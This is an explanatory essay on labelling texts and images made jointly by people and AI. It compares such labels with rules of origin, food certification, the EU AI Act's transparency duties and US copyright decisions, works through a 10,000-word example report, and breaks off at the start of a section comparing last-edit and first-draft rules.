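# Labeling mixed human and AI authorship: lessons from rules of origin and product certification

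## What a label on a mixed work could claim

A mixed work is a text, image or recording to which both a person and an AI system contributed content. The AI system may contribute ideas, structure, wording, images or edits. A columnist who asks a chatbot for counter-arguments and then writes every sentence alone has produced a mixed work, and so has a company that publishes a model's draft after correcting one date. A label on either work has to be true of the mixture and tell the reader something worth knowing, and these two requirements conflict surprisingly often.

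Mixed works are now common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, counting both pages that a model wrote outright and pages that a model edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) classes 5.2% of recent newspaper articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed. Both estimates rely on detection software, which analyzes only the finished wording. If a reporter took the angle from a chatbot and then wrote the article unaided, either study would probably count it as human.

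Labeling goods raised a similar problem long before labeling texts did. A car may contain an engine from one country and steel from another, yet the customs form has one line for its origin. Governments therefore wrote rules of origin, which assign a product to one source when several contributed to it. Food regulators wrote standards for words such as "organic". Anyone borrowing from these rules and standards first needs to specify what a label on a mixed work would mean.

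### Ideas, words, review and responsibility

The usual disclosure is a sentence stating that the author used AI in preparing the manuscript. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, calls such a statement "often true but weak". It doesn't specify who supplied the ideas, who chose the words, who reviewed the result or who answers for it. A reader could learn any one of these from a label and still not know the other three.

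Ideas and wording are the easiest contributions to separate. A person can rewrite every sentence of a model's draft without changing its argument, or work out an argument alone and have a model phrase it. Review is also separate from writing, since an editor may check a machine-written page line by line while a human author sends off a page unread. Xexéo therefore rates a text on several scales. The core scales cover how much the text changed after its first version, how it came into being (from wholly human to a multi-step AI pipeline) and how thoroughly anyone reviewed it. Optional scales cover the purpose of the AI use, who controlled the process, and whether an outsider could reconstruct it. Xexéo rates the article itself as the product of an iterative conversation with a model, with global restructuring, full human review and conceptual support from the model. A plain "AI-generated"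 label would not distinguish it from output that nobody had read.

A label could also claim that someone takes responsibility for the work. Publishers and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, hold that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, so the duty stays with the people who sign. But a signature does not show that the signer formed the judgments in the text. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that disclosure and provenance records can reveal AI involvement but cannot determine who understands, endorses and answers for the result. It describes peer review as a case of responsibility without ownership, because the reviewer is accountable for an assessment that may not really be their own. The University of Kent's *AI-generated content, trust and authorship* makes a related point about watermarks, which are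 signals in AI output that software can detect but readers cannot see. A watermark may show that AI was involved, but it does not settle whose work the text is.

Claims about ideas, wording and review concern the past, so nothing the author does after publication can make a false one true. Accepting responsibility is a commitment that a person can make at any time, even for a text that a model wrote entirely. Because rules of origin also concern the past, they help most with describing a work's history and little with deciding who should take responsibility for it.

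### A 10,000-word example

Take a report of 10,000 words with one named author, produced as follows.

| Words | Who wrote the first draft | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | The author | No model touched them |
| 3,000 | The author | A model rewrote them |
| 2,000 | A model | The author rewrote them |
| 1,000 | A model | Nobody changed them |

A model also proposed the outline. The author worked 40 hours, valued at $50 an hour, which comes to $2,000. The model cost $6.

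A label could truthfully describe the wording in several ways. The author drafted 7,000 of the report's words, a model worked on 6,000 at some stage, and a model was the last to work on 4,000. The outline complicates any claim about ideas, because a model suggested the structure even for the 4,000 words that no model worked on. The table doesn't show whether the author reviewed the last 1,000 words closely and found nothing to alter, or never read them. Only responsibility is simple, since there is one name on the cover. "Written by a person with AI assistance" and "contains AI-generated text" are both true of this report, but a reader would probably form quite different expectations from each.

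### Why readers cannot check for themselves

Economists sort a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. *Beyond Nutrition and Organic Labels* (Kuchler, Greene and colleagues, 2017), a study for the US Department of Agriculture, illustrates this with food. Whether a fruit is a banana or an apple is a search quality, because shoppers can see it before paying. Whether a steak is tender is an experience quality, because they discover it by eating the steak. Whether a farmer raised the animal humanely is a credence quality, because they can't tell by inspecting the meat or eating it.

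The term comes from Darby and Karni (1973), *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, a paper on expert services such as repairs. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, restate the problem. A car owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part, and the mechanic who made the diagnosis also sells the repair. Suppliers in this position tend to prescribe too much, and competition does not stop this. The evidence Chiu and Karni cite includes a finding that the general population in the Swiss canton of Ticino had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did.

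Human authorship is also a credence quality. A reader who finishes the example report can say whether it was clear and perhaps whether it was accurate, but will not know which 1,000 words came straight from a model. "A person wrote this" is a process claim, a claim about how something was made, which the finished text may not reveal. Under the original definition, a credence quality is expensive to check but not necessarily impossible. A client could check authorship by sitting beside the author for all 40 hours, but hardly any would.

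Reputation and warranties do little to keep sellers honest about credence qualities. As Kuchler and colleagues explain, a firm that sells tough steak as tender loses its customers once they have eaten it, so concern for its reputation keeps it honest. A firm that lies about a credence quality does not lose customers this way if none of them ever finds out, and a warranty gives little protection when the buyer cannot observe the failure it covers.

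### The lemons argument

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows that hidden quality can shut down a market. Its example is used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and that a buyer would value the same car at one and a half times that. Every car is then worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But buyers cannot see quality, so all cars sell at a single price, *p*, and only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*. That is less than the price, whatever the price is, so no cars are sold. Akerlof counts this lost honest trade as a cost of dishonesty, along with the money sellers cheat buyers out of.

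De Cooman (2025), in *EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion of the art market*, applies the argument to images made with generative AI. It holds only if buyers cannot tell AI images from human work and value the two differently, so that the seller of the less valued kind gains by not disclosing which it is. To show that buyers cannot tell them apart, De Cooman cites, among other things, the case of Boris Eldagsen, a photographer who won a category of the 2023 Sony World Photography Award with an AI image, then revealed what it was and declined the prize.

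The second condition is harder to show, because an AI image need not look any worse. De Cooman answers that origin matters to art buyers as reliability matters to car buyers, so a "lemon" in the art market is a work with the wrong origin, however beautiful. The *Salvator Mundi* sold as a copy for about $60 in the 1950s, and for $450.3 million in 2017, after experts had attributed it to Leonardo da Vinci.

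It is less certain that buyers mark down AI images in the same way. De Cooman cites an experiment that found a bias against them, and the results of five auctions. The *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, an early AI picture, sold for $432,000 against a high estimate of $10,000, while later AI works sold close to their estimates or, in one case, not at all. De Cooman admits that five auctions cannot establish a trend. The auctions also included no comparable human works, so they are better evidence that the novelty wore off than that buyers discount art because AI made it. What readers value in text is a separate empirical question.

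Suppose readers do value human writing more, and clients would pay $3,000 for a report that a person wrote unaided but $500 for one that a model wrote. Suppose also that no person will write a report for less than $2,000. Clients who cannot tell which is which will pay the average. When four in five reports are human work, the price is $2,500, and a seller who admits to using a model gives up $2,000. That extra $2,000 attracts more sellers who use models without saying so. Once the human share drops below 60%, the price falls below $2,000 and the human authors stop writing reports.

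Concealment is even more tempting when a work is mixed. If the only labels available are "human" and "AI", the example report's author can either disclose the AI use and accept the $500 price despite 40 hours of work, or say nothing. Akerlof noted that when there are many grades of quality, the bad can drive out the not-so-bad, and so on up the scale. An author who used a model sparingly has the most to lose from a label that ignores how much AI was used.

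Buyers can count on honest sellers to speak up only if sellers can prove their claims at little or no cost. Kuchler and colleagues reason that the firm with the best product has an incentive to prove it, the next best then does the same, and eventually buyers can take silence as an admission. This can work for fat content in food. An author's statement that no model was involved is different, because a liar can make it as easily as an honest writer.

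Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing or certification of sellers. Guarantees and brands mostly work because buyers eventually discover the quality, as a used car's owner does after a few months of driving. Certification can work even when buyers never find out. Caswell (1998), in *How Labeling of Safety and Process Attributes Affects Markets for Food*, explains that a truthful label turns a credence quality into a search quality, which the shopper can read off the packet before paying. Caswell adds that labelling policies need specific standards, backed by certification or enforcement to secure compliance.

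### The argument in four premises

The case for putting origin-style labels on mixed works can now be set out explicitly.

1. Readers value the origin of a work and cannot see it.
2. A rule can define the AI contribution.
3. Someone can check compliance, or can deter cheating.
4. The label informs readers at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises hold, such labels would make AI disclosure meaningful and hard to game. Later sections test them, mostly against the experience of customs and food regulators.

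The argument needs all of these conditions. If readers care only about how good a text is, writers gain nothing by hiding its origin and there is no lemons problem to solve. A definition is workable only if everyone who applies it to the example report gets the same result, so it has to specify how to treat the outline and the 5,000 words that both the human and the AI worked on. Checking and deterrence are alternatives, because a rule can survive without a reliable test if cheats have a fair chance of being caught another way and lose enough when they are.

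The last premise concerns both how readers understand a label and how much work it takes authors. American food companies may label meat "natural" if it contains no artificial ingredients or added colour and is only minimally processed. In a 2015 survey that Kuchler and colleagues cite, 64% of consumers believed the word also meant no artificial growth hormones. A label can therefore be accurate by its own standard and still mislead most of the people who rely on it. More detail might prevent such misreadings, but authors would have to supply it. Xexéo warns that every added scale requires more decisions from the author, which bring inconsistency, fatigue and false precision.

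## What AI disclosure rules require today

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required some people to disclose that AI made or altered what they publish. Article 50 of the AI Act, a 2024 regulation, creates two duties that matter for mixed works. Companies that supply AI systems must have those systems mark their output so that software can recognise it. People and organisations that use the systems must, in certain cases, put a visible label on the result. Much AI-written text needs no label, and a self-employed author may need one, so the title of Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) is an inaccurate summary of the law.

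Article 50 is short, and most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, but explained in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that it would formally adopt them once every translation was ready, and that they would apply only from then. Companies therefore had to prepare for August with a text that had no formal status yet. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

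Six independent experts, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, drafted the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which turns the two duties into specific commitments that companies can sign. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content* (2026). Signatories can therefore use it to demonstrate compliance, while non-signatories must do so by other means.

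### Marks for software and labels for people

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and releases it under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, except for private, non-professional purposes. For the 10,000-word report described above, the provider is the company behind the model, and the deployer is the author (or the author's employer, if there is one). A client who orders the report without deciding whether or how the author uses AI is probably not a deployer, since the Commission treats companies that commission work from advertising agencies the same way. A website that only hosts the report is not a deployer either.

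The provider's duty covers text, images, audio and video on any subject. The Act requires the system to mark its output and the provider to give people a way to detect the mark. The European Commission states that content "mixed with human-created material" still counts as synthetic. But providers do not have to record the content's full history, so a mark can comply with the Act while showing only that AI generated or altered something, not how much of it.

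For images, audio and video, signatories to the Code generally attach signed metadata to the file and embed a watermark in the content. Text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt passages shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and they accept that watermarks may be less reliable in longer plain text than in very long text. To compensate, a provider may restrict the detection tool for such text to verified experts, which might leave an ordinary reader of the report unable to check for a watermark.

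Systems that came onto the market after 2 August had to mark their output from the start. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026) notes that older systems had until 2 December. Nobody has to add marks retroactively, so much of the AI text already in circulation is likely to lack them.

### How much editing makes a text artificial

Article 50 does not require a mark when the AI system assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user gave it. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Editing is no longer standard if it makes material changes that affect the content's "meaning, style or intent". Whether an alteration is substantial depends on similar factors and has to be judged case by case.

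The Commission's examples are more helpful than its definitions. Grammar correction, spellchecking, minor stylistic polishing, transcription and translation need no mark. Summaries need one, as do paraphrases that change style, structure and meaning. Removing dust spots or red-eye from an image is exempt, but replacing a face is not.

Surprisingly, the exempt list includes translation. If the author had written the report in Spanish and a model had translated it into English, the translation would need no mark, even though the model would have chosen every English word. A 200-word summary of the same report would need one. The rule evidently depends more on meaning than on wording, on the assumption that a translation preserves the author's meaning while a summary involves new decisions about what matters.

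The Commission changed its mind about which edits need a mark. Its draft guidelines of May required one for translation and for colourising a black-and-white image, according to a summary by the law firm Covington (2026). The July text exempts both. The Commission reversed its position on these two ordinary operations in under eleven weeks, which suggests that the phrase "substantially alter" gives little guidance by itself.

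The 3,000 words that the author drafted and a model rewrote fall close to this line. If the model changed the argument, they need a mark. If it kept every claim and changed only the style, they still need one under the Commission's definition, which covers any material change to meaning, style *or* intent. But the Commission's example of a paraphrase that needs a mark changes structure and meaning as well as style. The definition is probably the better guide, because the exempt list covers only polishing that leaves the style as it was, though a provider could defend either reading.

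Providers also have to build this judgement into software. Many chatbots both write new text and correct existing text, and the Commission says that the duty does not apply to output with only minor alterations. The system would have to determine, for each reply, whether it had lightly edited a paragraph or rewritten it. A provider could avoid the problem by marking everything, but then a human author who asked for a spellcheck would get back text with an AI mark in it.

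The Commission sets no point at which human editing turns an artificial text into a human one, though it explains in some detail how much AI editing does the reverse. The 2,000 words that a model drafted and the author rewrote carried a mark when the model produced them. Heavy rewriting may destroy a watermark, but whether it does depends on the watermarking technique, not on a legal judgement about whose text it has become.

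The report carries no mark of the outline. If the outline was long enough, the system had to mark it, but the watermark was in the outline's wording and disappeared when the author wrote the report. A person can therefore take an entire argument from a model, phrase it unaided, and publish text with no mark.

### Which texts need a visible label

The deployer's duty is narrower. For text, it applies only when someone publishes AI-generated or AI-altered writing to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission considers a text published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay, and considers it to inform the public if it conveys knowledge, opinions or facts. The Commission's list of matters of public interest includes politics, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural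 development that may be a subject of public debate.

Whether the example report needs a label depends partly on who receives it. If the author wrote it as advice for one client, it needs none, because the Commission lists a consultant's AI-altered advice on regulatory compliance among the texts outside the rule. If the author puts the same report on a public website and it deals with, say, flood defences, the rule applies, even though the author produced it in the same way.

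An AI-generated fantasy novel is also outside the rule. The stated purpose of Article 50 is to reduce deception, impersonation, misinformation, manipulation and fraud, and readers don't turn to fantasy novels for facts about public affairs. The model's provider must still mark the text the model generates, so a publisher could sell a novel that is watermarked throughout but has no AI disclosure on the cover. This makes sense if the concern is misinformation, but it doesn't help readers who want a novel written by a person, and fiction is arguably where human authorship matters most to readers.

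A different rule covers images and recordings, and it requires deployers to label deep fakes on any subject. The Act defines a deep fake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. If the author illustrated the flood report with a realistic AI picture of a town under water in a flood that never happened, the picture would need a label.

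Artistic and fictional works get lighter treatment under these rules but not a complete exemption. A film with an AI replica of a dead actor still needs a disclosure, though a novel does not. The producers may place the disclosure where it does not spoil the film. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest the credits for some works, and a leaflet or ticket for exhibitions.

### When human review removes the label

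A text covered by the rule does not need a label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption does not cover deep fakes, so even if the flood report were fact-checked, its author would still have to label the picture.

The European Commission defines human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that an editor has the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses it. Correcting the grammar, having an editorial policy or quickly approving a text that nobody has examined is not enough. The Commission's examples of failure include articles that one AI system writes and another edits before a person checks the grammar,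 and a self-published AI book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The public must be able to find out who holds it and how to contact them. Outsiders can easily check only this part of the exemption.

The author can apparently also be the reviewer, because the Commission's definition requires knowledge, judgement and a real examination of the substance, but not independence. An author who knows about flood defences and checks every fact in the model's 1,000 words seems to qualify. Rewriting the model's 2,000 words for style without checking the facts is not enough, even if it took longer.

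An article loses the exemption if someone uses AI to modify, supplement or reformulate it after an editor has approved it. The Commission then treats the article as AI-generated again, presumably because the editor reviewed a different text. Only "substantive" AI changes have this effect, so a final spellcheck should be harmless. A newspaper that automatically generates new summaries of its approved articles, however, must either have someone check each summary or label it.

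Translation is again an awkward case. The Commission includes human-reviewed AI translations among the texts that qualify for this exemption, which implies that unreviewed ones would need a label. Yet it also lists translation among the minor alterations that need no mark. An unreviewed AI translation of a political article would then need a visible label for readers but no hidden mark for software. This mismatch seems unintended, but it is possible because Article 50 exempts standard editing from the provider's duty and not from the deployer's.

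### What readers can infer from a missing label

The exemption gives publishers a good reason to check AI text, which may well reduce errors, but it also means that a missing label is not evidence of human authorship. Suppose a model writes the entire report on flood defences and a qualified engineer checks it in six hours, at $50 an hour. The check costs $300, compared with $2,000 for the human work in the original example. It meets the review condition, so the publisher can leave off the label if it accepts responsibility for the report.

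Such a publisher could not safely advertise the report as human writing. EU consumer law prohibits misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics, and authorship might be one of them. But Article 50 does not require the publisher to say anything about authorship. Kuchler and colleagues described markets in which buyers can treat a seller's silence as an admission. Under Article 50, however, silence could mean that a person wrote the text, that a person checked it, that it is not about a matter of public interest, or that the publisher broke the law.

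Of the four things a label could describe, the two duties cover different ones. The provider's mark concerns wording, with an allowance for edits that preserve meaning. The deployer's label depends on review and responsibility once AI has been involved in producing the text. Neither shows who supplied the ideas. This is defensible in a law against misinformation, because a false claim about flood defences does the same damage whoever wrote it. But it does not solve the lemons problem, in which buyers want to know a text's origin even if every word is accurate.

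The review condition is also hard to verify. Under the Code, media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must identify who is responsible for review and describe their review procedures and staffing, but the Code expressly does not require them to document the review of individual texts. An inspector could confirm that a publisher has a reasonable policy and enough editors without learning whether anyone read the report's last 1,000 words.

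Those unread words also reveal what looks like a mistake in the Code. The author has signed the report and so probably holds editorial responsibility for all of it, but may never have read that part. Article 50 exempts text from labelling only if it has been reviewed and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so unread words need a label. The Code (Bontcheva and colleagues), however, applies its labelling rules only to text that nobody has reviewed *and* for which nobody is responsible. Taken literally, this excludes the unread words, because the author is responsible for them. The Code does not replace the Act, so the author would be unwise to rely on that definition.

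Large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two. If a self-employed author with a turnover of €60,000 counts as a small enterprise, the maximum fine is €1,800. In the earlier example, buyers would pay $2,500 more for a report that they believed a person had written. Hiding the use of AI in one report could therefore earn the author more than the maximum fine, even before allowing for the chance that nobody notices.

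Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that much will depend on how national authorities interpret the rules, since several central concepts must be assessed case by case. The final guidelines came out after Garina wrote this, but they largely leave the difficulty in place.

### Which icon fits the report

Deployers who need a label may use one of three free EU icons or design their own around the letters "AI". The basic icon shows only those letters, while the other two add the word "generated" or "modified", respectively. In user tests across several member states, the icons with a word were noticeably clearer than the letters alone.

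PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) describes three icons. "Generated" marks content that AI created entirely, without human editorial control. "Modified" marks existing human-made content later altered with AI. The basic icon is for general disclosure. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* adds that deployers can use the basic icon alongside their own text or an interactive layer with further details.

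Suppose the author publishes the flood report without the review that would exempt it. The label "generated" would be false for the report as a whole, because the author drafted 7,000 of its words. "Modified" is better, but it implies that a person wrote the text and AI then changed it, which is true of only 3,000 words. AI wrote another 2,000 words that a person then changed, and the last 1,000 had no human version. Bontcheva and colleagues describe the "modified" icon a little more loosely, as a sign of partial modification, so an author could probably defend using it. It would still mislead readers about 3,000 of the 6,000 words that a model worked on, and none of the icons describes text that a model wrote and a person then changed.

 

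The basic icon is the only one plainly true of the whole report, but it is also the least informative. It has the same weakness that Xexéo found in the usual one-sentence disclosure. The author could add a line explaining what the AI system changed, which Bontcheva and colleagues encourage deployers to do but do not require. A task force under the Code is to look for common ways of describing the type of AI involvement.

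The Code also allows a deployer to label only the part of a text that AI generated or altered, which suits the report better. The author could leave the 4,000 words that AI didn't touch unlabelled, put "modified" on the 3,000 that a model rewrote and "generated" on the 1,000 that a model wrote and nobody changed, and use the basic icon with a short note for the 2,000 in between. This works only if the four parts are separate sections. If they alternate sentence by sentence, the author has to use one icon for the whole report.

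The table applies these rules to each part, assuming the author publishes the report on a matter of public interest and accepts editorial responsibility. "Review" means that a competent person has checked the substance, including the facts.

| Part of the report | Provider's mark | Label without review | Label after review | Closest icon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 words: author only | No | No | No | None |
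| 3,000 words: author drafted, model rewrote | Yes, unless the changes were minor | Yes, if the changes were substantive | No | "Modified" |
| 2,000 words: model drafted, author rewrote | Yes on the draft, but it may not survive the rewriting | Probably, since no rule says when the text becomes human | No | Basic, with a note |
| 1,000 words: model only | Yes | Yes | No | "Generated" |

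## When processing gives a product a new origin

The European Commission's guidelines do not define when a model-drafted text becomes human writing. Customs law has an equivalent rule for goods, the substantial transformation test. Under this test, processing that turns inputs into a new and different product gives that product a new origin.

### The last substantial transformation

Under Article 60 of the Union Customs Code, the EU's main customs law, goods "wholly obtained" in one country, such as ore mined there or wheat grown there, originate in that country. When two or more countries contributed, the goods originate where they underwent their last substantial processing. That processing must make economic sense, take place in a business equipped for it, and either result in a new product or represent an important stage of manufacture.

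Under this rule, as *Guidance on non-preferential rules of origin* (2023) explains, a product always has an origin. Customs officers need one to apply quotas and other trade measures. A quota either covers a shipment or doesn't, so they cannot record a shirt as two-thirds Indian. Labels on texts don't have this constraint, so anyone who borrows the test should first consider whether a text needs a single origin.

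The meaning of "substantial" comes mostly from court cases. In one, a trading company had imported raw casein, a milk protein, and wanted German certificates of origin for it after having it ground, graded and packed in Germany. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1977 that processing is substantial only if the resulting product has "its own properties and a composition of its own" that it lacked before. Grinding didn't meet this test because it only made the casein finer and easier to use.

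American law has a similar test. In *Anheuser-Busch* (1908), a brewer imported corks, cleaned and treated them for use in beer bottles, and claimed a refund of the duty when it exported the beer. The refund was available only for materials used in American manufacture. The Supreme Court held that manufacture must produce a new article "having a distinctive name, character, or use", and it denied the refund because the treated corks were still corks.

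Assembly is harder to judge than cleaning or grinding. In *Gibson-Thomsen* (1940), an American appeals court held that Japanese toothbrush handles became new articles once a US firm fitted them with bristles. In *Uniroyal* (1982), the Court of International Trade held that Indonesian shoe uppers did not become new articles when a US firm attached the soles. The court reasoned that the upper was already the essence of the shoe, and that attaching a sole took far less time and money than making an upper. A handle could also be called the essence of a toothbrush, though perhaps less convincingly.

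In *Energizer* (2016), the same court considered a flashlight assembled in Vermont from about 50 parts, nearly all Chinese. It found no substantial transformation, partly because the parts had no other intended use when they arrived. If that reasoning applied to writing, filling in a detailed outline would be less likely to count as a substantial transformation. The outline in the example report came from a model, so even the 4,000 words that no model wrote or edited might not qualify as human-written.

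### Rules that avoid the word "substantial"

Governments have tried to make origin more predictable by replacing the general test with rules for particular products. Some of these rules use the Harmonized System, an international catalogue that numbers every type of goods. The first four digits of the number are the heading, and the first six are the subheading. Under a tariff-shift rule, processing gives a product a new origin if the finished product has a different number from its foreign materials.

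A case before the Court of Justice of the EU (2023) shows how a product's classification in the catalogue can affect its origin. A manufacturer hot-forms steel tube blanks, which are then cold-formed into finished tubes. Cold-forming moves the product from subheading 7304 49 to 7304 41 but not to a new heading, so a rule that requires a new heading would deny the tubes a new origin. The court had to interpret the term "hollow profiles" in the product-specific rule for these tubes and consider whether the rule was valid.

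A specified-process rule instead names the operation that gives a product its origin, such as weaving for cloth. Customs officers then need to know only whether the operation took place in the country, not how much it changed the product.

The EU also lists "minimal operations" that never confer origin, however much labour they involve. They include ventilating and drying goods to preserve them, removing dust, sorting, washing, cutting up and simple packing. A warehouse could employ hundreds of people to sort and bottle imported olives without changing the olives' origin.

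According to the European Commission's *Non-preferential rules of origin*, processing intended to avoid certain tariff measures is not economically justified, so it cannot give a product a new origin. For many goods, officers then assign origin to the country that supplied the major portion of the materials. Under a 2021 amendment published by the Council of the EU, they measure that portion by weight or by value, depending on the type of product.

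A tariff-shift rule for writing would need a catalogue of text types, such as outlines, reports, summaries and scripts. Whoever turned the outline into prose would give the prose its origin, so the model's contribution to the structure would not count. The author's 3,000 words would stay human because they were report prose both before and after the model rewrote them. The 2,000 words the model drafted would likewise stay AI writing. This rule is easy to apply because it ignores rewriting, however thorough. A specified-process rule that named "composing the sentences" would give the same results, though authors would need records of who composed the sentences.

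### De Cooman's test for art

De Cooman proposes using substantial transformation to decide whether an artwork is human-made. De Cooman rejects the simplest alternative, which is to call a work machine-made whenever its maker used generative AI, because the AI may have made only slight changes. That rule would also treat an image made from a one-sentence prompt the same as one that took thousands of detailed instructions.

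Under De Cooman's test, a work is human-made only if the human input is substantial relative to the machine's. A final human edit is not enough by itself, and merely sorting, classifying or assembling AI output is unlikely to be enough. De Cooman suggests measuring the human input by comparing the work before and after human editing and assessing the value the editing added.

De Cooman compares the human's contribution with the model's, whereas customs officers look only for the last substantial processing. Under the customs test, a country can do most of the work on a product and still lose its claim when a later country turns it into something new. If the model substantially rewrote the author's 3,000 words, they would be AI writing under the customs test but could remain human writing under De Cooman's, because the author supplied the argument and the first wording.

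The comparison is probably fairer to the author, but it is harder to apply. An officer looking for the last major change can stop after finding it, whereas someone comparing contributions has to reconstruct the whole history. De Cooman's proposed measurement also assumes that the human worked last. No human edited those 3,000 words after the model's work, so there is no "before" and "after" to compare.

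### How copyright divides a mixed work

Copyright law has long had its own test of human origin. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), the Office's 1973 manual already barred registration of anything that no human had originated. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies this principle to generative AI by requiring that a person control a work's expressive elements, meaning its words, images or sounds, and not just the ideas behind them.

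Earlier disputes between people show how much control authorship requires. One man had a printer rescale and reletter a set of maps, and a court held that he was the author because he had directed the work in detail and the printer had not changed its substance. An organisation that commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions did not become an author by doing so. The Office considers prompting closer to commissioning. The same prompt can produce many different outputs, which may omit things the user requested and include things the user didn't. In January 2025 the Office therefore concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone did not provide enough control. It left room to revise that conclusion as the technology changed.

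Effort alone does not count, so the 40 hours spent on the example report would not establish authorship. The model's outline would not undermine authorship either. The Office says an author can use a model to brainstorm or outline without affecting copyright in the text the author then writes, as long as the author refers to the model's output without incorporating it.

Human choices also matter in European copyright law. In *Painer* (2011), a dispute over portrait photographs, the EU's Court of Justice identified three stages at which a photographer can make free and creative choices: preparing the photograph, taking it and selecting the final version. De Cooman applies a generalised version of these stages to AI art, in which people conceive the work, the model does most of the execution, and people then choose or edit the result. The example report does not fit this division neatly, because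 the model also took part in conception by proposing the outline.

Unlike customs law, copyright divides a work among its sources. *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* (Ladhani, 2026) reviews six US registration decisions, several of which depend on this division. For *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated images, the Copyright Office registered Kristina Kashtanova's text and her selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the individual images.

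Two other decisions concern people who gave a model their own work. Kashtanova gave an image generator her own drawing, which remained clearly recognisable in the result, *Rose Enigma*. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that survived. Ankit Sahni gave an AI painting app one of his photographs and asked for a version in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, *SURYAST*, because it could not separate Sahni's contribution from the app's.

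Selecting and arranging material can be enough for copyright registration even when AI generated all of it. Kent Keirsey generated *A Single Piece of American Cheese* from a text prompt, then erased and adjusted parts of it by hand. The US Copyright Office first refused to register the image, but reversed its decision in January 2025 after Keirsey argued that he had selected, coordinated and arranged the material.

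This appears to conflict with De Cooman's view that sorting and assembling AI output is not enough. The two positions are compatible if the claim covers only the arrangement. An anthologist can own the order of the poems in a book without having written any of them. Difficulties arise only when the whole book has to be labeled on the basis of that limited claim.

The dispute over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* concerns such a verdict. Jason Allen entered prompts into Midjourney, an image generator, at least 624 times, chose one of the results, edited it in Photoshop and enlarged it. He then tried to register the whole image. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen likely could have registered his own contributions if he had excluded the underlying Midjourney image, which he declined to do.

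Allen sued in a federal court in Colorado, and both sides have asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. Law360's case page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, listed no ruling as of June 2026. A decision for Allen could weaken the Office's position on prompts, but the appeals court in Washington has held in a separate case, *Thaler*, that a copyrighted work must have a human author. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling.

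In the example report, the author could claim all 4,000 untouched words. The author would have to exclude the 1,000 words that a model wrote and nobody changed, because applicants must disclaim AI material when there is more than a trivial amount of it. In the 3,000 words that the model rewrote, the author could claim whatever original wording is still recognisable, as Kashtanova could with her drawing. In the 2,000 words that the author rewrote, copyright would cover the author's creative changes but not any sentences that remain from the model's draft.

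This describes the wording more accurately than any single origin could. But readers could not learn from it whose argument the report contains, because copyright does not protect ideas. The public record would also lack the detail, because a brief description such as "new artwork" satisfies the disclaimer requirement.

The system also depends heavily on what applicants disclose. The U.S. Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Office learned he had used it because the image had attracted national media attention. The Office also registered the whole of *Zarya of the Dawn* at first, before it learned how Kashtanova had made the pictures. It is presumably more likely to miss undisclosed AI use when the applicant is less famous.

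Hiding AI use is risky for applicants. Chauvet and Mottahed (2025), in *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful*, warn that the Office can cancel a registration that fails to exclude AI material, and that the duty to disclose extends to existing registrations. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration whose owner had knowingly failed to exclude another person's work. Anyone sued for infringement has a strong reason to look for such omissions and can use the court process to demand evidence, whereas someone reading a label on a report has no such reason to check it and no way to demand evidence.

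### Last edit or first draft

The example report's two rewritten parts show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose both rewrites were thorough enough to count as substantial.

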